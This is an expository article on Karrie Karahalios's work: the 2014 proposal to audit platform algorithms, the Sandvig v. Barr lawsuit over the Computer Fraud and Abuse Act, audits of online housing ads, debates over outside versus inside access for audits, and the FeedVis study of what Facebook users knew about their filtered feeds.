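# Karrie Karahalios on auditing algorithms and on what users know about curated feeds

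## The 2014 proposal to audit algorithms from outside

Karrie Karahalios is an American computer scientist who studies algorithm audits and what people understand about the automated systems they use. She earned four degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the last a doctorate in media arts and sciences in 2004, and joined the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that year. She has been a professor at the MIT Media Lab since September 2025. When it announced her appointment, the lab credited her with co-developing the algorithm audit and quoted her as saying, "Audits are a first step but there is more to do."

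In an algorithm audit, auditors systematically feed inputs to an automated system and study the outputs to infer how it behaves. Much of the demand for such audits comes from algorithmic curation, the automatic selection and ordering of what a user sees, as in search results or a social media feed. Nobody can check such a system from a single screen, because two people who type the same words into a search engine may get different pages, and neither knows what the other got. The companies also treat their ranking code as a trade secret.

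In May 2014, Karahalios and two Illinois colleagues, Kevin Hamilton and Cedric Langbort, joined first author Christian Sandvig, a communication scholar at the University of Michigan, in a conference paper on how outsiders could investigate algorithms. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed adapting a method that social scientists had long used to detect discrimination by employers and landlords.

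### The audit study

An audit study is a field experiment that tests for discrimination by sending matched applicants or letters that differ in one trait, such as race. In a famous example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers by post and fax. They sent invented résumés, each with either a very white-sounding or a very African-American-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks. According to *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, an applicant with a white name had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and an applicant with an African-American name about 15.

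In the spring of 1977, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for housing audits by human testers in 40 metropolitan areas. About 300 Black and 300 white testers worked in pairs matched for sex, age, general appearance, income and family size. Each member of a pair visited the same agent, asked for the same kind of home, then drove out of sight and filled in a form without talking to the other. Wienk, Reid and colleagues analysed 3,264 of these audits in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979). They estimated the rate of discrimination in housing availability at 27 percent in the rental market and 15 percent in the sales market. At the rental rate, a Black renter who visited four agents would have a 72 percent chance of facing discrimination at least once.

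The method is older and less official in origin than Sandvig and colleagues suggest when they credit government economists with inventing it in the 1970s. Saltman (1979), in *Housing Discrimination*, describes the 1977 tests as the culmination of seven years of audits by local volunteer groups. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace the method further back, to civic organisations that worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to document discrimination. No civil rights statute yet protected the people these groups spoke for, so the groups could rely only on evidence and persuasion. The practice therefore began as something close to the auditing by concerned citizens that the 2014 paper presents as a hopeful new idea.

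### SABRE, the airline reservation system

*Auditing Algorithms* opens with a case from before the web. American Airlines and IBM built SABRE, a computer reservation system that launched in 1960. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States were using its terminals to book seats on most airlines. Employees at American noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight listed, even when it was a poor match for the request. A group inside the company began choosing sorting criteria that favoured American's own flights, a practice it called "screen science". As the manipulation grew cruder, agents and rival airlines saw that the top result was often an American flight that took longer and cost more than the alternatives, and federal authorities opened antitrust investigations.

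The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the preferential display of American's flights was "the competitive raison d'etre" for building the system. Sandvig and colleagues use the term "Crandall's complaint" for the view that there is no point in paying for an expensive algorithm and then not biasing it in one's own favour.

In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the airline industry, adopted rules for reservation systems. Sandvig and colleagues quote a provision that required each system to give anyone who asked its current ranking criteria, the weight of each criterion and the programmers' specifications. They mistakenly cite Title 15 of the federal code. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) has the quoted words in Title 14, which covers aviation, at section 255.4, in a version that the government reissued in January 2004. The same section barred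 systems from ranking flights by any factor relating to the airline's identity, so an outsider could check the disclosed criteria against that rule.

The provision had expired almost ten years before the paper appeared. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) let most of the rules expire in January 2004 and kept those on biased displays only until 31 July. US airlines had sold their stakes in the reservation systems and were selling more tickets on their own websites, so the department saw little reason to keep the rules. A later, weaker rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), was still in force in July 2026. It requires a site that favours certain airlines to say so at the top of its results, but the site need not reveal its criteria or weights or let anyone scrape its pages.

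SABRE was easy to expose because its users could see that they were getting bad flights. Sandvig and colleagues worried more about systems that leave their users content. They cite the economist Benjamin Edelman, who found in 2010 that Google's own health service always came first for the health-related searches he tried, although the company had publicly denied using such hard-coded rules. Users might have been just as happy with that page as with any other, but it harmed competitors. Their other example involves no ill intent. In 2012 some women on YouTube tagged videos with revealing thumbnails as "responses" to popular topical clips, which led the site to recommend the videos to people who had been watching news and politics. Sandvig and colleagues thought this might drive people away from political content, though they admit that nobody had studied the effect. Studying such a case takes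 a planned test that measures the pattern across many users, because one odd recommendation proves nothing.

### Reading the code

The paper sets out five designs for such a test. The code audit is the most obvious and the closest to the airline rule. The platform gives researchers its algorithm to read, and they enter nothing into the live system. Sandvig and colleagues thought that companies would refuse unless compelled, and that publishing the algorithm would help spammers as much as researchers. Reddit, a discussion site that published most of its ranking code, kept one part secret to avoid helping spammers.

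Frank Pasquale, a legal scholar, had already proposed a way around both obstacles. Platforms would disclose their algorithms to trusted experts, who would hold them in escrow and examine them in the public interest without releasing them. Sandvig and colleagues call the idea noble and add that it would get companies used to routine inspection without revealing what the inspectors were looking for. They still thought it would fail, because the experts could not tell what a system does by reading its code. No programmer writes a line like "if the applicant is not white, discriminate". Large teams write these systems, and the results depend on the personal data that goes in. With enough variables, nobody can predict the output without plugging in actual values. A harmful result may appear only with one particular dataset, so they suggest treating discrimination as a property of the algorithm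 and data combined. They point to Reddit again, where expert programmers had read the same public code and publicly disagreed about what it did. Some of them ended up feeding it data and watching the results.

X, formerly Twitter, provided a large test of this argument when it published much of its recommendation code in 2023 and a major update in 2025, about 615,000 lines in total. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) started from the finished timeline and traced each component back towards its source. They found 13 places where running code depends on something that X did not release. The release omits the models that score every post and the working values of the 30 weights that combine the scores, which are all set to zero in the public version. Readers can therefore see which kinds of engagement X predicts, but not which kinds it rewards. X's language model, Grok, can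 label posts as spam or low quality, but the release contains neither its instructions nor any definition of the labels.

This confirms the 2014 paper's main point, and the trend since then has strengthened it, because a trained model is itself a product of data. Still, Bekavac and Mayer learned useful things from the code. They showed that the 2023 version multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else, and that these explicit boosts no longer run in the 2025 version. They also found an optional label for each post's political leaning, which a test of outputs would have missed because nothing in the released code uses it to rank or filter posts. The system can, however, log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each viewer received.

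Pasquale's escrow proposal is also stronger than Sandvig and colleagues allowed. Their objection defeats an escrow that holds only source code. Experts who also held the trained models and production settings, and who could run the system on data of their choosing, would be doing the experiment that Sandvig and colleagues wanted, with better control than any outsider has. Trust would remain a problem because, as Bekavac and Mayer note, outsiders cannot confirm that the code they are given is the code that runs. Langbort himself came close to this position two months after the paper. In *A Social Science Audit for Facebook's News Feed?*, Matias (2014) reports that Langbort suggested at a Harvard talk that a "test drive" of an algorithm could mean more than its code.

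### Testing without the code

The other four designs leave the code alone and work from what the platform shows.

In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask ordinary users what they did and saw on a platform, or get them to share their searches and results. The researchers send nothing to the platform themselves, so it has no grounds to complain. The answers may show a pattern, such as poorer users getting worse results, but not its cause, because the researchers did not assign users to conditions at random and other differences between users could explain the gap. The sample also has to include enough people from every group that might be harmed. People misremember or answer untruthfully, and Sandvig and colleagues cite survey research in which self-reports on sensitive matters were wrong as much as half the time. Software that records the screen avoids relying on memory, but few people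 will agree to use it for their medical or financial affairs. Vecchione and colleagues give a later example, in which a panel of volunteers for the news organisation The Markup installed a browser that logged data from their Facebook and YouTube accounts.

A scraping audit replaces the users with a script that sends the platform a long series of requests and saves the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* had recently done this to Netflix and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film. The method suits information that is already public, but again there is no random assignment, so causes remain uncertain. Website terms also usually forbid automated downloading, and researchers feared that breaking them was a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US law against unauthorised access to computers. One of the four authors had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly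 illegal.

The sock puppet audit is the design most like the résumé test. A sock puppet is a computer program or false account that poses as a user. Researchers can create hundreds that are alike in everything except one trait, assign that trait at random, and attribute any consistent difference in the results to it. They can give puppets traits that real people hesitate to discuss with a stranger, such as being HIV-positive or poor. However, the puppets put invented data into a working system. The company could call that harmful, and enough puppets might change the behaviour under study. This design also risked violating the CFAA. Karahalios and her co-authors judged it unworkable in many important cases unless a platform with nothing to hide consented.

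The authors found the last design, the crowdsourced audit, "the most useful and promising". It works like a sock puppet audit, but with people instead of programs. Researchers recruit many testers through an online job marketplace such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, tell each one what to do, and collect the results. They might pay people around the world to run the same searches, which would vary the location without deceiving anyone. The researchers keep control over the inputs, as they do with sock puppets, and get far more tests than a few hired actors could supply. The authors also expected this design to be legal, because a real person using a site open to everyone is unlikely to count as unauthorised. Although they thought it absurd that the law might forbid a program to act like a person while allowing the reverse, they were willing to rely on that difference.

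The drawback they stressed was cost, and they proposed using volunteers to reduce it. They called this variant a collaborative audit and modeled it on BiddingForTravel, a website where customers of the travel site Priceline pooled their winning and losing bids. Its members suspected that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as advice was false. Volunteers who pretend to be someone else still feed the platform false data. Those who use their own accounts bring years of history that no researcher assigned, which makes it harder to draw the comparisons that made puppets attractive. The team's first step towards a collaborative audit was FeedVis, an application that showed Facebook users what their feeds left out.

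Later researchers mostly used scraping and sock puppets instead, although these methods had looked legally hazardous in 2014. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 audits of online platforms. Of these, 87 scraped results without imitating any particular user, and 48 imitated one, usually with sock puppets. Crowdsourcing accounted for 32, and the only code audit examined open-source news apps.

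The results of sock puppet audits can quickly become outdated. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) spent about nine person-months repeating earlier sock puppet studies of TikTok and found that much had changed after three years. Automation may make these audits easier to repeat. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) has AI agents act as the sock puppets.

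### Opponents, deception and the law

Wienk and colleagues designed their 1977 survey of housing discrimination to give national and regional figures, not to investigate particular landlords. The foreword to their report warns against using it to rank cities; in one area with a measured discrimination rate of 30 percent, the true rate could have been anywhere from 3 to 57 percent. Audits of algorithms, however, have to single out particular companies. Sandvig and colleagues note that Google held up to 98 percent of the search market in some countries, so an audit of search engines there would in effect be an audit of Google. Each platform also works differently, so auditors must build their tools for one company at a time. An audit is therefore closer to an investigation of one company for wrongdoing than to a survey. Sandvig and colleagues expected "organized and powerful corporate opposition",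 especially from companies that had done something wrong, so they put little faith in designs that need the company's cooperation.

The proposal also stretches the word "audit", as its authors concede. At the Harvard talk, the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie asked whether the metaphor was tricky, since the classic social science audit looks most like the sock puppet design. Sandvig replied that it was imperfect but gave researchers a direction. Vecchione and colleagues later found people applying the term to almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including many that involved no experiment and did not examine discrimination.

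The objection that audits deceive people is harder to dismiss. Researchers waste the time of the people they test, including those who have done nothing wrong. They aim to show that some of these people are behaving immorally or even illegally, and they cannot ask for consent without ruining the result. Research ethics in the United States follows the Belmont Report, the country's basic statement of principles for research on human beings, and permits such studies when the benefits outweigh the harms. The harms can also be greater than the benefits. In 2001 a business professor at Columbia University studied customer service by writing to New York restaurants and falsely claiming to have got food poisoning there. The dean called it an "egregious error in judgment", and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued. Discrimination in housing and employment is a more important subject than customer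 service, and *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023), a commentary on a later talk by Sandvig, adds that courts have held the classic audits legal.

Sandvig and colleagues note that society let researchers in the 1970s lie to landlords and take up their time. The same test done by computer might be a crime, even though it would use so little of a large platform's processor time that the platform would probably never notice. They write that moving discrimination from people into software had the effect of "protecting the wicked". The comparison is fair where only a machine answers the request, but it is weaker for sites that pass messages between people, since a fake enquiry about a flat still reaches a landlord.

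They proposed "regulation toward auditability", in which the state would make sure that outsiders could test algorithms, rather than prescribe how algorithms should work or publish them. They wanted Congress to amend the CFAA to exempt audits in the public interest, and Karahalios went to court as a plaintiff for the same cause two years later. Some scholarly associations told members never to break a website's terms of service. They wanted scholarly associations to weigh those terms against the value of the research, like any other ethical concern. They also called for funding for a permanent observatory that would routinely audit the big platforms, with roles for government, researchers and concerned users.

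The European Union has since moved partway toward this goal by different means. Its Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to non-public data from very large platforms when they need it to study systemic risks. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the Act neither mentions nor excludes source code, and they offer their 13 gaps as a list of things to request. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros for three breaches of the Act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

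Even with access, an auditor needs a standard for what counts as a failure. Accountants compare a company's books with agreed standards, and the airline regulators barred the carrier's name from affecting the order of flights. Sandvig and colleagues acknowledged that no similar standard existed for news feeds or video recommendations. They expected audits to find behaviour that was legal but troubling, and to force a debate they said they had so far avoided, about how people want these systems to behave.

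## The housing audit and the lawsuit over researchers' right to test websites

Auditors of housing websites, unlike auditors of news feeds, have a legal standard to test against. The US Fair Housing Act bars discrimination against seven protected classes, including race and sex. As *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) notes, the Act also covers steering, in which an adviser, unprompted, guides people towards some areas and away from others because of who they are. Sandvig and Karahalios planned to test property websites for this kind of discrimination. They described the plan to a federal court in 2016, in a lawsuit over whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) made such research a crime. Their team published a housing audit in 2020.

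### The housing audit

*Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* (Asplund, Eslami and colleagues, 2020) reports two audits, one of advertisements and one of property recommendations. Karahalios was the last author and had advised Asplund's (2019) master's thesis on the same project. The team looked for indirect discrimination, which they defined as a correlation between what people see and their protected traits, even if the system does not know or use those traits. A site that does not collect data on race can discriminate in this sense if it bases what it shows on browsing habits that differ between racial groups.

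The sock puppets therefore needed a browsing history that suggested a race or gender. The US District Court for the District of Columbia summarised the original plan in *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018). A program would create bots, each running several sock puppets. The bots would search property sites while also behaving online in ways correlated with members of a particular race, and would save the listings they saw. The plan relied on tracking companies, which follow people from site to site with cookies and infer their race, income or religion. Asplund and colleagues called building such a history "training" and set out how to verify a trained profile. Without that check, a finding of no difference could mean only that no tracker had detected the training.

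Karahalios (2020) separately published the data, which the team collected from 7 December 2018 to 19 March 2019. For each ad, they recorded the time, the page, the training the profile had received and, where possible, the image and title. They used digital fingerprints to remove duplicate images, then classified the ads by subject and targeting. For each visit to a property site, they recorded the place searched and each top result's location, price and number of rooms.

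The number and type of housing ads differed with the race that a profile's history suggested. The property recommendations differed with its gender.

A hypothetical example shows how this kind of audit separates discrimination from noise. Suppose researchers train ten profiles on websites popular with white readers and ten on websites popular with Black readers, then send all twenty to the same pages at the same times. The first group gets an average of 12 housing ads per profile and the second gets 9. That gap of 3 may be noise, because ad auctions change from moment to moment and even identical profiles rarely get identical pages. So the researchers also run twenty profiles with the same history, split them at random into two groups of ten, and compare the averages. They repeat the split 1,000 times. If only 8 of the splits produce a gap of 3 or more, noise is a poor explanation for the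 difference between the trained groups. If 300 do, the audit hasn't found evidence of discrimination.

The researchers control the browsing history, so they can say that it caused a difference in ads, but a history that suggests race may also suggest income. The difference may come from the advertiser's targeting, rival bids or the platform's own predictions about who will click. Counting ads also does not show that anyone missed out on a home, and the data cover only a few sites during one winter.

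Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta now adjusts its bidding for housing ads to keep the racial and gender mix of people who see them close to the mix for ads in general.

House hunters have also begun to ask language models for advice, and auditors now test those models. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* compares seven models for signs of steering. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) tested how models rank listings and found no effect from names that signal both race and class. The null result is more convincing because one set of names signalled both higher-status race and higher-status class, so bias on either count should have pushed the rankings the same way. However, the test covered only one city, and it used models working from supplied listings rather than the products that house hunters use.

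### The lawsuit

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its Washington branch filed the complaint on 29 June 2016, according to ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr* (2016). The defendant was the US Attorney General, so the case's name changed with the officeholder, from *Sandvig v. Lynch* to *Sandvig v. Sessions* and then *Sandvig v. Barr*. The five plaintiffs were Sandvig, Karahalios, the computer scientists Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University, and First Look Media Works, which published the news site The Intercept.

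They challenged the part of the CFAA that makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. A first offence carried up to a year in prison, or up to five years in aggravated cases. The Justice Department had read this provision to cover people who broke a website's terms of service, and many property sites banned bots and scraping. Mislove and Wilson planned to post fictitious jobs and job seekers on hiring sites, which banned false accounts, to see how the sites ranked the candidates. They would title each fake vacancy "This is not a real job, do not apply".

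The plaintiffs argued that the provision violated their rights to free speech and to petition the government. They also said it was too vague and let private companies write criminal law.

The government said that the researchers had nothing to fear, and produced a statement from a senior official who did not expect them to be prosecuted. In his first ruling, in March 2018, Judge John Bates answered that "many things that we do not expect in fact come to pass". Prosecutors had already charged a woman who used a false Myspace account to bully a teenager. One of the counts rested only on her breaking the site's terms, and a court later threw out her conviction on that count.

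Bates then read the statute more narrowly than either side had. He held that it concerned which information people accessed, not their purpose or method. He reasoned that scraping a public page records what the visitor may already see, and that a bot does faster what its owner could do by hand. The housing plan was therefore lawful under the CFAA, which left Sandvig and Karahalios with no claim to pursue and put them out of the case. The housing team began collecting its data eight months later.

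Bates thought the false accounts on hiring sites violated the CFAA, because they gave access to pages that other visitors could not see. He let Mislove and Wilson continue with their claim that punishing them for this would violate their right to free speech, and dismissed everything else.

When the US District Court for the District of Columbia decided *Sandvig v. Barr* in March 2020, Mislove and Wilson were the only plaintiffs with a live claim. Bates went further than he had in 2018, holding that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA, even when the terms forbid false accounts. To access a computer without authorisation, a person must get past an "authentication gate", for example by using someone else's password. A researcher who signs up under an invented name and uses the account's own password does not bypass such a gate.

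Bates reasoned that terms of service are long, change often and go largely unread, so they give poor warning of what is criminal. He added that enforcing them through criminal law would turn "each webmaster into his own legislature". He also relied on the rules that courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour and avoid constitutional questions where they can. Since the research was not a crime, he did not decide whether the First Amendment protected it, and he dismissed the case as moot.

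He also left open whether a site could withdraw permission by sending a researcher a cease-and-desist letter, and whether using a real company's details to open an employer account would be a crime. Wilson had once used borrowed business details on the hiring site CareerBuilder, but he promised not to in the planned research.

### Van Buren and the definition of hacking

The Supreme Court took up the same provision in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant in Georgia had searched a licence-plate database in return for money, a purpose for which he was not allowed to use his work access. Legal Sidebar's *From Clickwrap to RAP Sheet* (2020), written before the decision, noted that the case could settle whether breaking terms of service was a crime. The ACLU filed a brief that cited *Sandvig v. Barr* throughout and urged the justices to rule that it was not.

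In June 2021 the Court ruled for the sergeant by six votes to three. It held that people exceed their authorised access only when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, and not when they look at permitted information for a bad reason. The majority observed that the government's reading could make it a crime to embellish a dating profile. In a footnote, it declined to say whether only technical barriers can make information off limits or contracts and policies can too. Bates had answered that question for consumer websites, but ZwillGen's *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020) points out that his ruling does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia.

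The researchers obtained an unusually clear ruling on their own methods, which the ACLU then put before the Supreme Court. MIT has said that their case changed the US definition of hacking, but that overstates its effect. Congress did not amend the statute, and Bates said that he was following the clear weight of earlier decisions, including one from a federal appeals court in 2016. The change that binds the whole country came from *Van Buren*, a case about a police officer in which Karahalios was not a party.

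The case may also have influenced prosecutors. In May 2022 the Justice Department announced a new CFAA policy and listed conduct that would not by itself justify charges. One example was creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, which is close to what the plaintiffs had proposed. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

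Contract law is now a greater danger to researchers than the CFAA. Bates noted that breaking terms of service could still have consequences in civil law. In LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that scraped LinkedIn members' profiles, an appeals court held that scraping public profiles probably did not violate the CFAA. But in November 2022 a trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through contractors who opened false accounts. A court might be more lenient with a university than with a business selling data, but few researchers can afford a lawsuit to find out.

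A platform can also shut researchers out. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. Their method was close to the user-based designs that had seemed legally safest in 2014. Students and researchers without a wealthy institution behind them are least able to take such risks, so the law can affect who does audits and which companies they examine.

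### A fuller method, and its gaps

Karahalios, Sandvig and Wilson joined four other researchers in writing a longer guide to the method, *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021). It shares a title with the 2014 paper, but the seven wrote it as practitioners who had carried out more than 35 audits between them. The guide divides an audit into nine areas of decision, including timing, page layout, measuring personalisation and communicating results. Timing matters because companies often change their algorithms without announcing it and keep no public record of what people saw.

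The guide also distinguishes audits from the A/B tests that companies run themselves. An A/B test shows two versions of a page to different users to study how they react, while an audit studies the system. Metaxa and colleagues define audits as external evaluations based only on "outward-facing aspects". That definition excludes the code audit, one of the five designs in the 2014 paper.

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 algorithm audits and found that they had repeatedly exposed harm. For example, an audit of Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder found that men ranked higher than women with equivalent features. Wilson co-wrote that audit, which appeared in 2018 while the lawsuit was under way. Bandy thought that researchers had paid too little attention to advertising, to Twitter, TikTok and LinkedIn, and to people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. The housing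 audit addressed some of these gaps, since its puppets could combine a race with a gender.

Urman and colleagues found other gaps in their later review. Most audits concerned Western countries, especially the United States, and used English. Many studied only a few traits and treated them crudely, for instance by treating gender as binary.

### Testing from outside and access from inside

Metaxa and colleagues open their guide with a case that shows what outside tests can miss. In 2012 Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor with no arrest record, searched for her own name on Google and found an advertisement headed "Latanya Sweeney. Arrested?" She then tested more than 2,000 real names and found that ads were up to 25 percent more likely to suggest an arrest record for a Black-sounding name than for a white-sounding one. But she could not tell why without inside data. The advertiser might have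 targeted Black names on purpose, or Google's system might have learned that people clicked on arrest ads more often when they searched for those names. The two explanations call for different remedies.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) generalise this objection in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argue that testers who can only submit inputs and read outputs have too little access. A model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so testers who find no failures may simply have missed them. With access to the model's internal workings, auditors can search for failures much more efficiently, trace a behaviour to its source, and retrain a copy to see whether a harmful ability is merely hidden. The researchers also want auditors to have documents and information about training data, which querying the model cannot supply.

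The objection is strongest when an auditor wants to show that a system is safe, and matters less when the aim is to prove that harm is occurring. Sweeney did not need Google's code to show that its ads treated names differently, and the housing team did not need a property site's code to find a difference by gender. Outside testers can also be sure they are studying the product the public gets.

When auditors need a company's consent for inside access, they lose independence, because the company can choose friendly auditors, narrow their questions or delay their findings. This is the usual objection to Casper and colleagues, but a law could compel access. The European Union has tried this for large online platforms, while the leading AI companies have begun to admit evaluators by agreement.

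Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers choose the question and apply to a national regulator, which decides whether to approve them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request only if it lacks the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, such as trade secrets, and it must then propose another way to meet the request.

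The article also entitles eligible researchers to data that are already public on the platform. The European Commission fined X partly because its terms of service forbade these researchers from scraping. Such terms can put a platform in breach of European law, whereas researchers in the United States had gone to court because violating similar terms might be a crime.

AI companies offer deeper access on terms they set. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it would give six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.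 Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Both groups are close to the work they examine, but a bank cannot choose its examiners or end the arrangement. The European researchers have a stronger legal position but weaker tools, because Article 40 gives them access to data about a platform but no general right to run experiments inside it. The AI evaluators may learn much more about a system, but they depend on the company for access. Under both arrangements, there is still a need for auditors who can test a system without anyone's permission.

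## What Facebook users knew about their feeds

While working out how to audit platforms, Karahalios and her colleagues also studied how much users knew about algorithmic curation. *A Path to Understanding the Effects of Algorithm Awareness* (Hamilton, Karahalios and colleagues, 2014) describes a party of professors from outside computer science, almost none of whom knew that Facebook filtered its News Feed. A prize-winning professor of medicine asked, "Why in the world would they do that?" Even some computer science graduate students who routinely used the site didn't know. The team's early survey work suggested that fewer than 25 percent of regular users knew.

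The team then built FeedVis, a Facebook application that showed users their filtered feed beside all their friends' posts. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) tested it on 40 people and published the results as *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*. Karahalios was one of the eight authors.

### The participants and the question about Sarah

The researchers recruited 40 people in and around Champaign, Illinois, through posters, emails to local groups and Facebook posts. They set quotas to make the sample roughly match the US population in gender, age, race and socioeconomic status. The participants were 18 to 64 years old, and all but one used Facebook at least once a day. The researchers set no quota for ties to the university, and 21 participants studied or worked there.

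The researchers first asked each participant questions that tested awareness indirectly. They asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a public story, visible on her page to all her friends, and then asked whether it would appear in their own News Feed. They also asked whether participants ever missed stories they would have liked to see, and why. Participants who counted as unaware expected Sarah's story to appear and attributed missed posts to scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely.

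### How FeedVis worked

FeedVis used Facebook's application programming interface (API), which let outside programs request data with a user's permission. It filled a column called "Shown Stories" with posts from the participant's own News Feed, and another called "All Stories" with everything the participant could have seen by visiting each friend's page. It then matched the posts' identification numbers to find which posts Facebook had left out of the feed. Facebook allowed 600 requests a minute, so the columns covered a week at most, and less for people with many friends.

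The "shown" column may have included stories too far down the feed for the participant to have reached, although participants remembered nearly all of the "shown" stories that the researchers picked at random to check. The "All Stories" column left out posts that Facebook had already removed as spam. Matias reports that when someone raised this at the team's Harvard talk in 2014, Sandvig replied that outsiders could not recover those posts.

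Participants worked through four views. The Content View put the two columns side by side, with shown stories on a blue background and hidden ones on white. The Friend View grouped friends by the share of their posts that had reached the participant's feed in the past week: "rarely shown" (0 to 10 percent), "sometimes shown" (45 to 55 percent) and "mostly shown" (90 to 100 percent). A friend with six of 20 posts shown, or 30 percent, fitted none of these groups.

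The other two views let participants change the result. In the Friend Rearrangement View, they could move friends from one category to another. In the Content Rearrangement View, they were given ten shown and ten hidden stories, chosen at random, and said which they would switch.

### Who knew about the filter

Of the 40 participants, 25 (62.5 percent) did not know that Facebook filtered their feeds. Some of the 25 may have been unsure rather than unaware, since Matias's account of the talk describes the 62.5 percent as "not aware or uncertain". Even if the participants had been a random sample of users, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 47 to 76 percent, so the study could not show that most Facebook users were unaware.

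Most of the 15 who knew their feeds were filtered had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more from some friends than from others. One had more than 900 friends and felt that only about 30 of them ever appeared in the feed. Seven reasoned that Facebook had to filter posts because there were too many to show. Only three had learned about the filtering from other people or the news.

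The aware participants used Facebook more actively than the rest. They visited it an average of 27 times a day, though a few very heavy users raised that figure, while the others averaged seven. All 15 posted at least occasionally and had used at least one setting to adjust their feeds. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group were aware. Facebook showed page managers how many people each post had reached, which made some of them suspect that their personal posts did not reach everyone either.

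The paper's table of test results seems to have two rows swapped. It gives a chi-squared value of 14.14 for adjusting the feed and 4.23 for managing a page, but the counts in the text give about 14.1 for managing a page and 4.2 for adjusting the feed. Managing a page was therefore the stronger clue. The link with adjusting the feed is weak, and a two-sided Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

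Eslami and colleagues concluded that people need "active engagement" to discover an algorithm without outside help. This is plausible for page managers, since Facebook showed them evidence of filtering. But people who used feed settings may have done so because they already knew about the filter. Aware participants told the researchers that they adjusted their feeds for this reason, and 13 people began using feed settings only after the study had shown them what Facebook hid. In addition, 19 of the 25 unaware participants had used a setting without discovering the filter.

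The researchers found no noticeable link between awareness of the filtering and years on Facebook, number of friends or the share of friends' stories shown. They inferred that people learn nothing about the filter merely from seeing a filtered feed. However, with groups of 15 and 25 people, they could reliably have detected only large differences.

### Anger, and then acceptance

Fifteen of the unaware participants were very surprised at how much longer the "All Stories" column was. One compared it to waking up in "the Matrix". Across both groups, 19 people were dissatisfied or angry, often because Facebook had hidden posts by family or close friends. One participant saw a post from a friend who needed support and said she would have replied if she had known. Another couldn't understand why his brother was only "sometimes shown". Nine objected to Facebook choosing for them at all, while a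 few thought a free service was entitled to do so.

Eleven of the unaware participants found that they had misjudged friends whose posts never appeared. Seven had assumed that these friends did not post, and a few thought the friends had left Facebook. Others had taken the silence personally. The paper's title comes from a woman who had never seen anything from one friend and had concluded that they were not close. Eslami and colleagues suggest that whenever a Facebook developer adjusts a parameter, someone may wrongly feel unloved. That is speculation, but the participants' stories show that people used the feed to judge their friendships.

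When participants could rearrange the results, they moved 43 percent of their friends to another category on average, but only 17 percent of the stories. Eslami and colleagues took the first figure as a sign that the algorithm did not capture people's strong feelings about whom they wanted to see. The two figures are hard to compare because there were three categories for friends and two for stories. Someone choosing at random would have moved 67 percent of friends and 50 percent of stories. Relative to those rates, the gap between friends and stories is smaller but does not disappear.

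The Friend View's bands also limit what can be concluded from the 43 percent. They left out friends with a middling share of posts shown, such as the one with six in 20, and classified friends who seldom posted only roughly. If a friend posted once that week, the share shown was either 0 or 100 percent, so one decision by Facebook could make that person "rarely shown" or "mostly shown". Participants may often have been correcting a result based on very few posts from one week rather than the algorithm's usual treatment of a friend.

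By the end of the session, 21 of the 40 participants had come to appreciate the filter. Many of the hidden stories were likes, comments and birthday greetings that friends had exchanged with one another, and participants were glad to be spared them. One, who had arrived convinced that Facebook was "screwing it all", found nothing he wanted to change. These reactions show that these participants preferred their feeds to seeing everything on their friends' pages, but not whether they would have preferred Facebook's filter to a different one.

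### The follow-up

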